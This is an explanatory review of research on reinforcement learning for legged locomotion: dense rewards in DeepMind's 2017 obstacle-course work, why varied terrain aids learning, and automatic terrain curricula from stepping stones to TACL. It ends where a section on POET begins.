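In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, OpenAI's paper on contests between simulated bodies, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) wrote that Heess and colleagues at DeepMind had obtained complex behaviour by engineering complexity into the environment and by "engineering dense reward functions for these environments". They argued that the complexity in their own experiments came instead from other learning agents in a simple environment.

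The first criticism is correct, but it hardly counts against DeepMind's hypothesis, which depends on a rich environment. It does show that some of the design effort had moved from the reward to the courses, since someone still had to choose hurdles, gaps and platforms that would require different skills.

The charge that the rewards are dense is correct, but the formulas do not support the suggestion, in the phrase "for these environments", that DeepMind fitted the rewards to the courses. Each body had one formula for every terrain. The formulas contain no hurdle heights, gap widths or wall positions, and no terms for jumping, crouching or turning. In the worked examples, the posture and centre-line terms slightly penalise crouching and turning.

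Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI also used a dense reward, to help their agents learn to stand and move before they could win a contest. They adapted it from earlier locomotion rewards, including those of Duan and colleagues. They defended it much as DeepMind defended its own, saying that they had not tuned the weights and that no dense term covered many of the complex skills that emerged. But OpenAI gradually reduced its dense reward to zero, leaving only the reward for the result of the contest, while DeepMind's agents received theirs throughout training. The 2017 terrain results therefore cannot show that obstacles would be enough with a sparse reward, such as a single reward at the end of the track.

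DeepMind's claim that it did not tune its rewards also needs some qualification. Heess and colleagues say the rewards differ between bodies because they adapted earlier formulas, and the walker and the quadruped use the same reward weights, which fits that explanation. But they tried two termination rules for the humanoid, and they reported sensitivity to the reward function, which suggests that they had tried more than one reward. The speed cap also varied, since they "usually" set it to 4 metres per second.

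The formulas were not unusually short either. The walker and humanoid rewards have five terms each and the quadruped's has three, while Duan and colleagues used only two for their walker. For humanoid running, *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) listed four reward terms for a standard MuJoCo version, six for Roboschool, another set of simulated tasks, and eight for its own simulator. By that count, DeepMind's humanoid reward was ordinary, even though the humanoid's courses were much harder than a flat track.

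The reward was simple in that it was generic. It encouraged forward progress, discouraged bad posture and wasted effort, and stayed the same when hurdles replaced gaps. But it was dense, and it drew on the designers' knowledge of how a body should move. Because the reward or the termination rule directly encouraged moving forward and staying upright, those behaviours cannot count as emergent. Jumping over gaps, crouching under platforms and turning at walls can, since each became worthwhile only when an obstacle was in the way.

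## Why would harder terrain make learning easier?

Heess and colleagues suggested that "choosing a seemingly more complex environment may actually make learning easier", and they gave two reasons. First, a course with obstacles of many sizes includes some that a beginner can get past, so an agent can discover skills, such as jumping, that it would otherwise never find. Second, varied ground penalises gaits that work in only one setting, so training favours more general gaits that hold up better on unfamiliar ground.

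### Discovering a jump by chance

A walker can learn to clear hurdles only if it sometimes clears one by accident. As an invented example, suppose an untrained walker has a 1 in 100 chance of clearing a low hurdle and a 1 in a million chance of clearing a tall one. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 attempts.

| Hurdles | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
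| All low | 100 | Almost certain |
| All tall | 0.01 | About 1% |
| Half low, half tall | About 50 | Almost certain |

At first, the mixed course gives only half as many successes as the low one, with almost none of them on tall hurdles. Its advantage comes later, because a walker that has learned to jump low hurdles will occasionally clear a taller one, and a course with only low hurdles never rewards jumping higher. If practice on low hurdles raises the walker's chance of clearing a tall one to 1 in 1,000, another 5,000 attempts at tall hurdles will produce about five successes, which training can then reinforce.

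Making every hurdle taller would make learning harder. The argument therefore depends on hurdles that start low enough for a beginner to clear and rise in steps small enough for skill at one height to help with the next.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks*. In their example, an agent in a long hallway can move forward or back and receives a reward only at a goal. If the goal is 20 steps away, an agent that moves at random has a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of walking straight to it. If the agent instead has 20 tasks, with goals at every distance from 1 to 20 steps, it can explore each task using what it has learned from the others. Once it can reach the goal 19 steps away, it needs only one more step forward to reach the goal 20 steps away.

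The size of the gain follows from the exploration rule, which has the agent make a random move at step h with probability 1/(h + 1). The agent follows the known route for 19 steps with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 19/20 = 1/20, then makes a random move with probability 1/21. Half of those moves go forward, so the chance of following the route and then moving forward is 1 in 840. The agent also picks one of its 20 policies at random in each episode, so the overall chance is at least 1 in 16,800, about 60 times better than moving at random. In a hallway of 40 steps, the same calculation gives about 1 in 131,000, compared with one in a trillion for random movement.

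Xu and colleagues proved that with a sufficiently diverse set of tasks, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially, whereas a single task can require exponentially many. Their setting differs from DeepMind's obstacle courses in two ways. Their agent keeps a separate policy for each task, while DeepMind's agents used one policy for a whole range of obstacles. The tasks in their main worked case also differ only in where the reward is, whereas a hurdle changes the physical problem as well as the route to the reward.

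The same paper includes an experiment closer to DeepMind's. The team used PPO to train a simulated two-legged walker on courses with stumps, then counted how many of 121 test courses it mastered. Averaged over ten runs, walkers trained on stumps up to 0.3 high (in the simulator's units) mastered 28.1 courses, those trained on stumps 1.3 to 1.6 high mastered 41.6, and those trained on stumps 2.6 to 3.0 high mastered 11.5. The last group's standard deviation was 10.9, almost as large as its average, so some runs probably learned very little. An algorithm that selected its own training courses also came to use middle heights more often. But each group trained on a narrow range of heights, so the experiment is more direct evidence for training at moderate difficulty than for training on a mixture of difficulties.

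### Hurdles that rise along the track

Heess and colleagues trained the planar walker on two kinds of hurdle course. One had low and high hurdles in random order, and the other had hurdles that grew gradually taller along the track. During training, they tested both policies on an easy course with low hurdles and a hard course with tall ones. The policy trained on gradually taller hurdles improved faster.

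When hurdles get taller along a course, the difficulty adjusts to the walker's ability, because the walker reaches a tall hurdle only after clearing the lower ones. If three low hurdles come before the first tall one, a beginner that clears each low hurdle with probability 0.1 reaches the tall one in 1 episode in 1,000. When that probability rises to 0.9, the walker reaches it in 73% of episodes. Early training data therefore come almost entirely from hurdles that the walker has some chance of clearing, and taller hurdles enter the data as it improves. If the hurdles are in random order, a tall one may come first, and a beginner can spend the rest of the episode stuck in front of it. Later algorithms measure an agent's progress and adjust the difficulty directly.

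The team introduced this test by explaining why very tall hurdles alone would be poor for training. The result shows that the order of the obstacles affects the speed of learning, but since both courses included low hurdles, it doesn't show how much a mixture of heights helps compared with a single height.

The curves also come from one "representative" policy for each course, without averages or ranges over several seeds, so readers cannot tell whether the gap is larger than the usual difference between two runs. The walker learned its skills regardless of the seed, but different runs can take different amounts of time to learn the same skill.

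### Selecting gaits that work in more than one place

On a flat track, very different gaits can earn almost the same return. Heess and colleagues suggested that the well-known sensitivity of locomotion to small changes in the reward may come partly from a kind of overfitting, where the agent settles on an odd solution that happens to work in one setting. Varied ground widens the gap in performance between such a solution and a general one.

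Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low shuffle scores 100 points per episode on flat ground and a gait with higher steps scores 95, because lifting the feet takes effort. Training on flat ground favours the shuffle. On rubble, the shuffle leads to trips and scores 20, while the higher steps score 85. If half the episodes take place on rubble, the shuffle averages 60 and the higher steps average 90, so training now favours the higher steps by 30 points under the same reward function.

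*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot that can either walk or roll. When trained in simulation on randomly uneven ground, the robot always learned to walk. A rolling policy trained on flat ground stayed stable on bumps of up to 1 centimetre, about a sixth of the robot's leg length, but succeeded only about a quarter of the time on bumps of 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres and failed on larger ones. Uneven terrain favoured the sturdier gait but kept the robot from learning to roll, so varied terrain can reduce the range of behaviour that emerges as well as increase it.

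To test whether hurdles produce a sturdier gait, Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and quadrupeds on either flat ground or hurdles. They then changed the friction of the ground, added strips of rubble, altered the strength of the motors or tilted the track. The policies' inputs did not reveal these changes, so agents trained on hurdles could not benefit just by reading terrain heights. Policies trained on hurdles tended to be more robust than those trained on flat ground, sometimes notably so.

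This evidence has the same weakness as the hurdle-order test, since the team again plotted representative policies without statistics over seeds. They also normalised the returns separately for each condition, which makes it hard to tell how much performance either policy lost. The hurdle course was both harder and more varied than the flat one, so a third group trained on identical hurdles would have helped to separate the effect of variety from the effect of having to jump.

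### Varied starting states and simple policies

Earlier in 2017, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues found the same kind of overfitting in standard locomotion benchmarks (*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*). They replaced the usual neural network with much simpler policies. A linear policy computes each motor command as a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. The slightly richer RBF policy first passes random combinations of the readings through sine functions.

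The linear policies were competitive with published neural-network results on most of six benchmark tasks, and the RBF policies beat those results on five. On the humanoid, the linear policy scored 6,440 and the published network scored 6,482. Impressive-looking running on these benchmarks evidently did not require a complicated policy.

The policies were also brittle. Benchmark episodes start from nearly the same pose and end when the body falls, so the agent only experiences states close to its normal stride. Rajeswaran and colleagues called the resulting policies "trajectory-centric". Their walker moved well when it started upright, but a small push could make it fall, and it could not get up again. Their swimmer could not turn back if something changed its heading.

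The researchers then varied the starting states. The walker began some episodes lying on the ground, and the swimmer and a four-legged body called the ant began facing in random directions. After training, they pushed the walker and a one-legged hopper for half a second, or turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each body travelled. Policies trained from varied starts performed best, even though training had included no such disturbances. Reda and colleagues later found the same benefit with other bodies, although learning was slower.

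Varied starts also exposed differences between the policies. On the new walker task, an RBF policy with 500 sine features scored highest, followed by a neural network. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. This fits the prediction that diverse conditions widen the gap between solutions that look equally good in a narrow test.

However, Rajeswaran and colleagues changed more than the starting states. They also removed the termination rules, altered body masses and motor strengths, and adjusted the rewards. The new walker reward penalised any difference between the torso's height and a target height, and the swimmer's reward included a term for facing the right way. Getting up and turning do not count as emergent in these tasks, because the rewards directly encouraged them. For the walker and the hopper, the researchers also tested policies trained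 without termination but with narrow starts, which helps to isolate the benefit of varied starts.

### Changing the terrain and keeping the reward

Later robot experiments come closer to testing the effect of terrain alone. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021) took an existing method for training Cassie, a two-legged robot, to walk on flat ground. They added random staircases to the simulation and left the reward unchanged. The robot had no camera, so it could respond to a step only after touching it. Their first successful version used a more complex reward, but they removed its terms one by one and found that the extra ones were unnecessary.

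Each condition had five policies, trained with different seeds and tested on simulated stairs. Policies trained without stairs almost never climbed them, though they sometimes got down without falling. Policies trained with stairs did best at both climbing and descending. Under these policies, the robot lifted its feet much higher and brought them down more steeply, although the reward had no term for stairs. On a real staircase, one of these policies succeeded in eight of ten climbs and all ten descents.

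The staircases varied in height and length but did not get harder during training, so Cassie needed no schedule of rising difficulty. Policies without memory failed even after training on stairs, presumably because a robot that cannot see has to infer the shape of the ground from its recent steps. On flat ground, the stair-trained gait used more energy for a given weight and distance than the gait trained without stairs (0.46 compared with 0.38). A general gait can thus be worse than a specialised one on the terrain the specialised one was trained for, as in the invented example of the shuffle.

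In *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of variety in terrain matter for HRP-5P, a life-sized humanoid robot. In simulation, a policy trained on a flat, rigid floor lasted an average of 5.6 seconds on bumps of up to 1 centimetre and 1.35 seconds on bumps of up to 2 centimetres. With a policy trained further on uneven but rigid ground, the real robot walked over small obstacles in several trials, but failed within a few steps in all five trials on a soft mat.

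Training on ground that was always soft solved that problem, but in this policy's single trial the robot struggled on a flat floor and made unnecessary, dangerous twists of its ankles. The best policy trained on ground of varying softness and unevenness, and it succeeded in six of nine trials on the test terrains. Two of its three failures came from conditions outside its training, either standing on a slope or obstacles taller than 4 centimetres. The flat-trained policy had received less training than the others, but the failures on soft ground still suggest that variety helps mainly with the properties that the designers vary.

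In Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, training on slopes had a similar effect on a real four-legged robot. The team trained all its policies with the same reward and tested each in ten trials across the side of an incline, in a facility that imitates the Moon's surface. The policy trained on flat ground with no variation fell in nine trials. A second policy, trained on flat ground with varied friction and body properties, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. A third, trained on increasingly steep slopes, either crossed the incline or stopped partway. All three performed about equally well on flat ground.

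The comparison between the last two policies is the most informative, although the slope-trained one had also received more training. Naik and colleagues used only one policy per condition, so these results again don't account for differences between seeds. The results suggest that the robot may have learned to stop to avoid the penalty for falling. If so, training on slopes did not remove the reward's influence, since even the slope-trained policy sometimes stood still.

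Experiments repeated with several seeds do not always favour variety. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested a humanoid robot with modified feet and extra batteries on a soft gym mat. Policies trained with randomised simulator settings collapsed with all three seeds, while the paper's own method, which disturbs the joint forces during training, kept the robot walking steadily with every seed. That method also adds variety, but of another kind, so what is varied seems to matter more than how much.

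Some robots also cope with unfamiliar ground without any terrain variety in training. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy that could adjust the robot's joint stiffness trained only on a flat floor, with varying loads, and later walked on mud, grass and sand. *CARO* (2026) likewise compares methods trained only on flat ground, to study how well a policy can adapt to changes it did not encounter in training. Grass and sand mostly disturb a gait the robot already has, but stairs require much higher steps, which Cassie learned only when its training included stairs.

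## How is terrain difficulty raised during training?

A terrain curriculum starts an agent on easy ground and moves it to harder ground as it improves. DeepMind's 2017 track worked as a simple curriculum because its hurdles grew taller along the way. Later researchers wrote explicit rules for choosing the terrain. These rules differ mainly in what triggers harder ground, which can be training time, the agent's reward, how often it crosses the terrain, how far it walks or how fast it is improving.

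### Schedules set in advance

The simplest schedule raises difficulty at fixed points in training, regardless of how well the agent is doing. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) used one as a baseline for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that had to match a commanded speed on flat ground in simulation. The highest commanded speed rose from about 1.4 metres per second at the start to 2.5 after 1,000 training updates and 3.6 after 2,000. The robot improved quickly at low speeds, but when the faster commands were introduced, its failures filled the training data, it practised the slower speeds less, and its performance at those speeds fell sharply.

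A schedule can avoid this by waiting until the agent is ready. *ALLSTEPS* (Xie, Ling and colleagues, 2020) compared several such schedules on stepping stones, where a two-legged body has to place each foot on a particular stone. Each stone could lie up to 20 degrees to the left or right of the previous one and up to 50 degrees above or below it. The team divided these turns and slopes into an 11 × 11 grid, with a straight, level step in the middle. They used PPO to train a humanoid and the robot Cassie in simulation, with five rules for picking squares from the grid.

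| Rule | Stones the agent practises on |
|---|---|
| Uniform | All 121 squares, equally often, from the start |
| Fixed order | The middle square first, then a larger block of squares at each of six stages |
| Fixed-order boundary | The same six stages, but only the outermost ring of each block |
| Hard stones favoured | Mostly squares where the agent is expected to do worst |
| Adaptive | Mostly squares where the agent is expected to do slightly worse than its best |

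Under the fixed order, stage k covers the central (2k − 1) × (2k − 1) squares, so the first stage has one square, the second has nine and the sixth has all 121. Training moves to the next stage when the average total reward passes a threshold.

The adaptive rule has no stages. It uses the second network, which PPO already trains to predict returns, to estimate how well the current policy would do on a stone in each square. If C is this estimate and C_max is the highest estimate on the grid, the rule picks the square with a probability proportional to

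exp(−10·|C/C_max − β|)

where β sets the preferred difficulty. The humanoid had β = 0.9, so it practised most on stones with an expected return of about 90% of the best. Setting β to 0 gives the rule that favours hard stones. The table applies both settings to three stones with invented estimates.

| Stone | C/C_max | Share of practice, β = 0.9 | Share of practice, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 27% | 0.1% |
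| Medium | 0.9 | 73% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.2% | 99.7% |

The bodies learned to cross the stones under the fixed-order, boundary and adaptive rules, at about the same speed when averaged over five training runs. With uniform sampling or a preference for hard stones, the humanoid learned to balance on the first stone and stay there. It received 2 points for every step it stayed up, so standing still earned up to 2,000 points per episode, and difficult stones gave it little chance of earning more. It got stuck in this local optimum even though every run began with a policy that could already walk in a straight line on flat ground. Under the fixed order, the humanoid needed 2,500 points to move up a stage, so it could not do so by standing still.

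The result shows that a rich environment does not always produce rich behaviour. The reward, the body and the range of stones were the same under every rule. Training under the uniform rule included the full range from the beginning, with some easy stones, yet the body learned to stand still. A schedule is not always necessary, since Cassie later learned to climb random staircases without one. It seems to matter most when early successes are too rare for attempting the terrain to earn more reward than a safe alternative such as standing still.

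Each of the rules that worked had a weakness. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues also varied the distance between stones and measured how far apart the stones could be before the humanoid fell. On straight, level courses, the policy trained with the adaptive rule managed 1.45 metres in all five tests, compared with 1.20 for the fixed order and for uniform sampling. It was also the only one to climb a continuous 50-degree slope, though not in every test. But on a single steep step down, the fixed-order policy managed 1.50 metres and the adaptive one only 0.90. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because training with the adaptive rule seldom included the most extreme stones, while the fixed order always included them once it reached the last stage.

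Training in the fixed order may stall before that stage, because each stage increases step length, steepness and turning together, and some combinations may be physically impossible for the body. The agent then never tries a long, level step that it could have managed. The adaptive rule can increase length, steepness and turning at different rates, and it reached sharp turns well before steep slopes. Xie and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule for tasks whose difficulty is hard to judge in advance, and the simpler fixed order for other tasks.

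### Keeping the terrain partly passable

Also in 2020, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal robots to walk without cameras (*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*). They measured how much of the time a robot makes progress on a given terrain, which is easier to interpret than reward. A list of parameters, such as step height, describes each simulated terrain, and their method keeps a changing collection of these lists. The method is a form of particle filter, a statistical technique that tracks an unknown quantity with many sample guesses, called particles. Here each particle is one list of terrain parameters.

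1. The collection starts with parameters spread over the whole range or close to flat ground.
2. Simulated robots walk on the terrains. A time step counts as a success if the robot moves in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second, about a third of its top speed. It counts as a failure if the robot is slower or the episode ends early.
3. The average of these results is the terrain's traversability. The method aims for values between 0.5 and 0.9.
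4. Each particle gets a weight equal to the share of its trajectories that fall in this range.
5. The method draws a new collection, picking particles with probabilities proportional to their weights. Useful terrains therefore multiply, while terrains that are too easy or too hard disappear.
6. Each parameter may then shift to a neighbouring value, with a fixed probability. Robots train on the new collection, and the cycle repeats.

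Suppose the robots make progress 98% of the time on 5-centimetre steps, 70% on 10-centimetre steps and 20% on 18-centimetre steps. Only the 10-centimetre steps are in the target range, so they fill the collection, and random shifts then add some slightly lower and slightly higher steps. Once the robots make progress on the 10-centimetre steps more than 90% of the time, those steps lose their weight and the collection moves towards higher ones. This works only if similar parameters give terrains of similar difficulty, which Lee and colleagues state as an assumption. The method needs no separate tests because it scores the same trajectories that train the policy.

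The resulting controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. It also walked through mud, snow and running water, although the simulator contained only rigid ground. Besides the curriculum, two other design choices contributed to these results. The team first trained a policy with full knowledge of the terrain and then trained the final policy to imitate it from the robot's body readings. A built-in generator also supplied a basic stepping motion, which the policy adjusted.

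The robot's response to tripping is nevertheless relevant to the question of emergence. When a front foot caught on a 16.8-centimetre step, the robot lifted it as high as 22.5 centimetres on the next swing, compared with 12.9 on flat ground. Engineers have to program this reflex into conventional controllers, but Lee and colleagues had not specified it anywhere in training, and the generator that makes the robot step does not explain why it stepped higher after a collision.

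### A grid of levels

A simpler rule soon replaced the particle filter, partly because many more robots could now be simulated at once. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of ANYmal robots at the same time on a single graphics processor. All the robots shared one piece of terrain, which the simulator could not easily change during training. The team therefore built every terrain in advance as a grid of square tiles, and changed the difficulty a robot faced by moving it to another tile.

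The tiles measure 8 metres on each side and come in five types: flat ground, slopes, rough ground, scattered obstacles and stairs. As the level increases, the height of steps and obstacles goes from 5 to 20 centimetres, and the angle of slopes from 0 to 25 degrees. Slopes and stairs form pyramids, so a robot can cross them in any direction.

1. Each robot gets a terrain type and starts on the easiest level.
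2. It begins an episode in the middle of its tile, with a random direction and speed to follow for up to 20 seconds.
3. If it walks past the edge of the tile, it moves up one level for the next episode.
4. If it covers less than half the distance that its commanded speed requires, it moves down one level.
5. Otherwise it stays where it is.
6. A robot that completes the highest level goes to a random level of the same terrain. This keeps the training data varied and prevents the policy from losing skills it no longer practises.

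The table shows one robot on the stairs over four episodes, using invented numbers. Levels are 1 centimetre apart, and the robot heads straight for one side of the tile, 4 metres away.

| Episode | Step height | Commanded speed | Half the required distance | Distance covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 0.30 m/s | 3.0 m | 4.5 m | Passes the edge, moves up |
| 2 | 11 cm | 0.30 m/s | 3.0 m | 3.4 m | Stays |
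| 3 | 11 cm | 0.38 m/s | 3.8 m | 3.4 m | Moves down |
| 4 | 10 cm | 0.30 m/s | 3.0 m | 1.0 m, then a fall | Moves down |

In episodes 2 and 3 the robot covers the same distance on the same stairs, but it fails only with the faster command. If the command is slower than 0.2 metres per second, a robot that obeys it cannot travel 4 metres in 20 seconds, so it cannot move up in that episode.

The rule tends to produce a particular success rate even though it doesn't specify one. Suppose a robot on 10-centimetre steps moves up a level after 70% of episodes and down a level after 20%, so that it gains half a level per episode on average. If the figures are reversed on 14-centimetre steps, it loses half a level per episode there. It will spend most of its time between the two, near the height where it is equally likely to move up or down. That height rises as the shared policy improves.

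Unlike the particle filter, the grid also does not require generating new terrain, resampling parameters or estimating how the policy performs on each terrain, which the robots' positions already show. In Rudin and colleagues' run, the positions after 500 updates showed that the policy crossed slopes and walked down stairs but still had trouble climbing stairs and crossing obstacles. After 1,000 updates, robots had reached the top level of every terrain type. The whole run took 1,500 updates and less than 20 minutes.

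In simulation, the trained policy almost always succeeded on stairs with steps up to 20 centimetres high, the tallest used in training. Scattered obstacles were harder, and its success rate fell steadily as they got taller. On slopes steeper than 25 degrees, also the limit in training, the robot could not climb but sometimes managed to slide down. The team says it is essential to begin with easier terrain, but reports no comparison with and without the curriculum on the same terrain. It did train robots without the curriculum to study how the number of robots affects learning, but it lowered the steps and obstacles for those runs. The stepping stones are therefore better evidence on whether an easy start is necessary.

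*TactileStep* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still uses a grid of terrain that stays fixed during training, as in 2021. It trains a humanoid with pressure sensors in its soles on 10 difficulty rows and 20 terrain columns. A tile in row r, counting from 0, has a difficulty of (r + η)/10, where η is a random number between 0 and 1, so difficulty in row 7 lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Stairs range from 5 to 23 centimetres, so if step height rises linearly with difficulty, steps in that row would be about 17.6 to 19.4 centimetres high. Robots start on low to medium rows and move up or down according to how well they follow the commanded velocity.

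### Following the agent's progress

On a grid, someone has to put the levels in order. That is easy for stair height alone, but harder once speed varies as well. It is not obvious whether walking slowly up stairs is easier or harder than running over gravel, and the answer may differ between robots. Li and colleagues avoid the question by measuring learning progress, which is the change in a task's average reward between two consecutive evaluations:

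LP = R_now − R_before

The probability of choosing a task is proportional to exp(LP/β). The temperature β controls how strongly practice concentrates on the tasks with the most progress. It is unrelated to the β in *ALLSTEPS*. The next table gives an invented example with β = 2. Its last column shows an earlier variant, absolute learning progress, which ignores whether the change is up or down.

| Task | Change in reward | Share of practice, learning progress | Share of practice, absolute learning progress |
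|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0 | 10% | 8% |
| Improving | +4 | 76% | 61% |
| Too hard to learn yet | 0 | 10% | 8% |
| Getting worse | −2 | 4% | 22% |

The rule gives little practice to mastered tasks and hopeless ones, because practising either brings no improvement. Both still get some practice, so the agent can notice when a hopeless task becomes learnable. The variant in the last column gives more practice to tasks the agent is getting worse at, which should help it recover skills it is losing. In the experiments, however, large random swings in reward on difficult tasks took practice away from easier ones early in training.

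Li and colleagues compared their rule with absolute learning progress, uniform sampling, favouring tasks with low reward, favouring tasks where the second network's predictions were furthest off, and the clock-based schedule. The first test used eight speed ranges on flat ground, up to 4 metres per second. Their rule started with the slow ranges and then moved to faster ones, without information about their order. When progress on the fastest range levelled off, it returned to slower ranges where performance could still improve. It had the lowest error in most speed ranges. It also did best in a second test, which had six types of terrain and no obvious order of difficulty.

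The largest test had 600 tasks, combining five ranges of forward speed, six ranges of turning speed, five terrain types and four levels of terrain difficulty. A task counted as learned if the robot stayed up for more than 900 steps and kept its errors in forward and turning speed below 30%, with an added penalty for falls. The learning-progress rule reached a success rate of 80% within 1,500 training updates, while most of the other methods had not reached 80% after 3,000.

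A policy distilled from this one then ran on a real ANYmal D at up to 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel. As far as the team knows, no one had made this robot go faster on rough ground. The new speeds did not require a new reward formula, since the nine reward terms and their weights are the same ones Rudin and colleagues published in 2021. However, the commands, the robot model and the final training stage had also changed.

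Li and colleagues did not compare their method with the most important baseline, the level grid, which raises the difficulty for each robot only after that robot succeeds. The only handcrafted curriculum they tested raised speeds on a fixed schedule. They also compared average rewards only on tasks that their own method had learned, which favours that method. The overall success rate avoids this bias and is better evidence.

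### Drawing paths across an unsorted map

The learning-progress rule still chooses from a list of terrain types and levels. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single map with no such labels. Its method, TACL, keeps the map fixed and changes the path the robot has to follow, which is a series of waypoints. This changes the difficulty because the same platform can be easy or hard depending on the direction the robot approaches from.

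TACL repeats four steps.

1. The current policy follows random paths across the map. The method labels each stretch between two waypoints 0 if the robot reaches the next waypoint in time, and 1 if it falls, runs out of time or fails in some other way.
2. One neural network compresses a description of each stretch into a short code. The description contains the terrain heights along the stretch, the heights along the previous stretch and the angle of the turn between them.
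3. A second network, the evaluator, learns to predict from this code how likely the current policy is to fail.
4. A search program moves waypoints around at random, looking for paths with a predicted failure rate near a chosen target. It always keeps a change that brings the path closer to the target. It sometimes keeps a change for the worse, so that it does not get stuck, but does this less often as the search goes on. The policy then trains on the resulting paths.

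The targets centre on moderate difficulty, and their range stays the same throughout training. The paths still get harder because the evaluator learns from the latest policy. A platform that caused a 60% failure rate early on may cause 5% later, so the search has to find something taller to reach the same target.

In the first experiment, the map had platforms and blocks between 5 and 60 centimetres high. After 16,000 rounds of training, a simulated four-legged robot trained with TACL climbed onto and down from platforms in 94.54% of trials, compared with 39.57% for one trained on random paths. The difference is 54.97 percentage points, although the paper's text gives 55.97 and its abstract gives 56.3%. The robot trained on random paths did not get much beyond platforms of around 30 centimetres. As with the stepping stones, having the whole range of difficulty available from the start was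 not enough for the robot to learn the harder terrain.

The evaluator has to be accurate for this to work. When Liu and colleagues removed the network that compresses the terrain and trained the evaluator on raw height data, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.3%. On 1,000 random paths, the policy's success rate then dropped from 94.6% to 47.4%, not far above the 35.2% achieved without any curriculum.

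The second experiment compared TACL with a handcrafted curriculum from Extreme Parkour, an earlier system for four-legged robots. The handcrafted curriculum has four obstacle types, one of which is called "parkour". Each type has ten difficulty levels, and each piece of terrain has a fixed path. TACL used the same terrain but drew its own paths. The table shows success rates on newly generated terrain at the hardest level.

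| Obstacle | Handcrafted, 5,000 rounds | Handcrafted, 50,000 rounds | TACL, 5,000 rounds | TACL, 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 94% | 82% | 18% | 98% |
| Gaps | 78% | 30% | 24% | 96% |
| Parkour | 81% | 62% | 4% | 47% |
| Hurdles | 93% | 89% | 72% | 96% |
| Average | 86.5% | 65.75% | 29.5% | 84.25% |

Liu and colleagues report that TACL beat the handcrafted curriculum by 18.5 percentage points after 50,000 rounds of training. But the handcrafted curriculum did best early and then declined. At 5,000 rounds it averaged 86.5%, slightly above TACL's final score. A designer who tested the policy regularly and kept the best version would have had little reason to prefer TACL on these courses. Random paths gave a success rate of 0% on all four obstacles, so both curricula were far better than none.

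TACL has a clearer advantage when the robot leaves the prescribed path. Liu and colleagues had robots approach platforms of up to 50 centimetres from many directions. The TACL policy succeeded in 98.42% of trials and the handcrafted policy in 58.68%. The researchers attribute the gap to the fixed paths in the handcrafted policy's training, where the robot met each obstacle from almost the same angle. That would also explain why more training made the handcrafted policy worse on new terrain, much as training on one flat track favours gaits that work only there.

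### What designers still decide

Automatic rules have taken over the order of practice, but people still supply the terrain, its limits and the definition of success.

| Method | Terrain and range set by hand | Rule or target set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Stones with turns of up to 20° and slopes of up to 50° | A reward threshold, or the preferred difficulty β |
| Lee and colleagues | A small set of types, such as hills and steps | Progress above 0.2 m/s for 50–90% of the time |
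| Rudin and colleagues | Five types, with steps of 5–20 cm and slopes of 0–25° | Up at the tile's edge, down below half the required distance |
| Wang and colleagues | Rough ground, stairs of 5–23 cm and platforms of 5–40 cm | Up or down by how well the robot follows its commanded velocity |
| Li and colleagues | Five types with four levels, including stairs of 5–20 cm | The temperature β, with no order of difficulty |
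| Liu and colleagues | One map with platforms and blocks of 5–60 cm | A time limit for each stretch and a range of target failure rates |

The limits matter because skills often stop close to them, as happened with the 25-degree slopes. Designers can also make a task easier outside the schedule. Xie and colleagues trained on stones five times as wide as those in their pictures, so that a body moving at random would land on them more often. As a result, the trained bodies sometimes missed the narrower stones.

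The reward can also affect the choice of terrain. Learning progress is a change in reward, so if a designer doubled every reward and kept the temperature the same, practice would concentrate more heavily on the tasks improving fastest. In the invented example above, the improving task's share would rise from 76% to 96%. The level grid avoids this scaling problem by measuring distance, and the particle filter avoids it by measuring speed in the right direction. Both still depend on the reward indirectly, because the reward shapes the policy whose movement they measure.

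Human knowledge still helped on the parkour obstacle, where TACL did poorly. Crossing it takes a particular manoeuvre, which people had designed into the handcrafted path but which the automatic search rarely found. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the search hints or demonstrations for such cases. None of the six methods adds a kind of obstacle that its designers left out, although Lee and colleagues drew on POET, an earlier algorithm that also creates new terrain.

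## Can an algorithm invent the terrain?

A terrain curriculum selects from ground that someone has already designed. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), from Uber's AI laboratory, introduced an algorithm that creates its courses during training. POET starts with flat ground, changes it at random, and keeps the changes that suit the agents it is training. Later methods replaced its hand-set test for which changes to keep with a more general measure called regret.

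### A shared test: the two-legged walker

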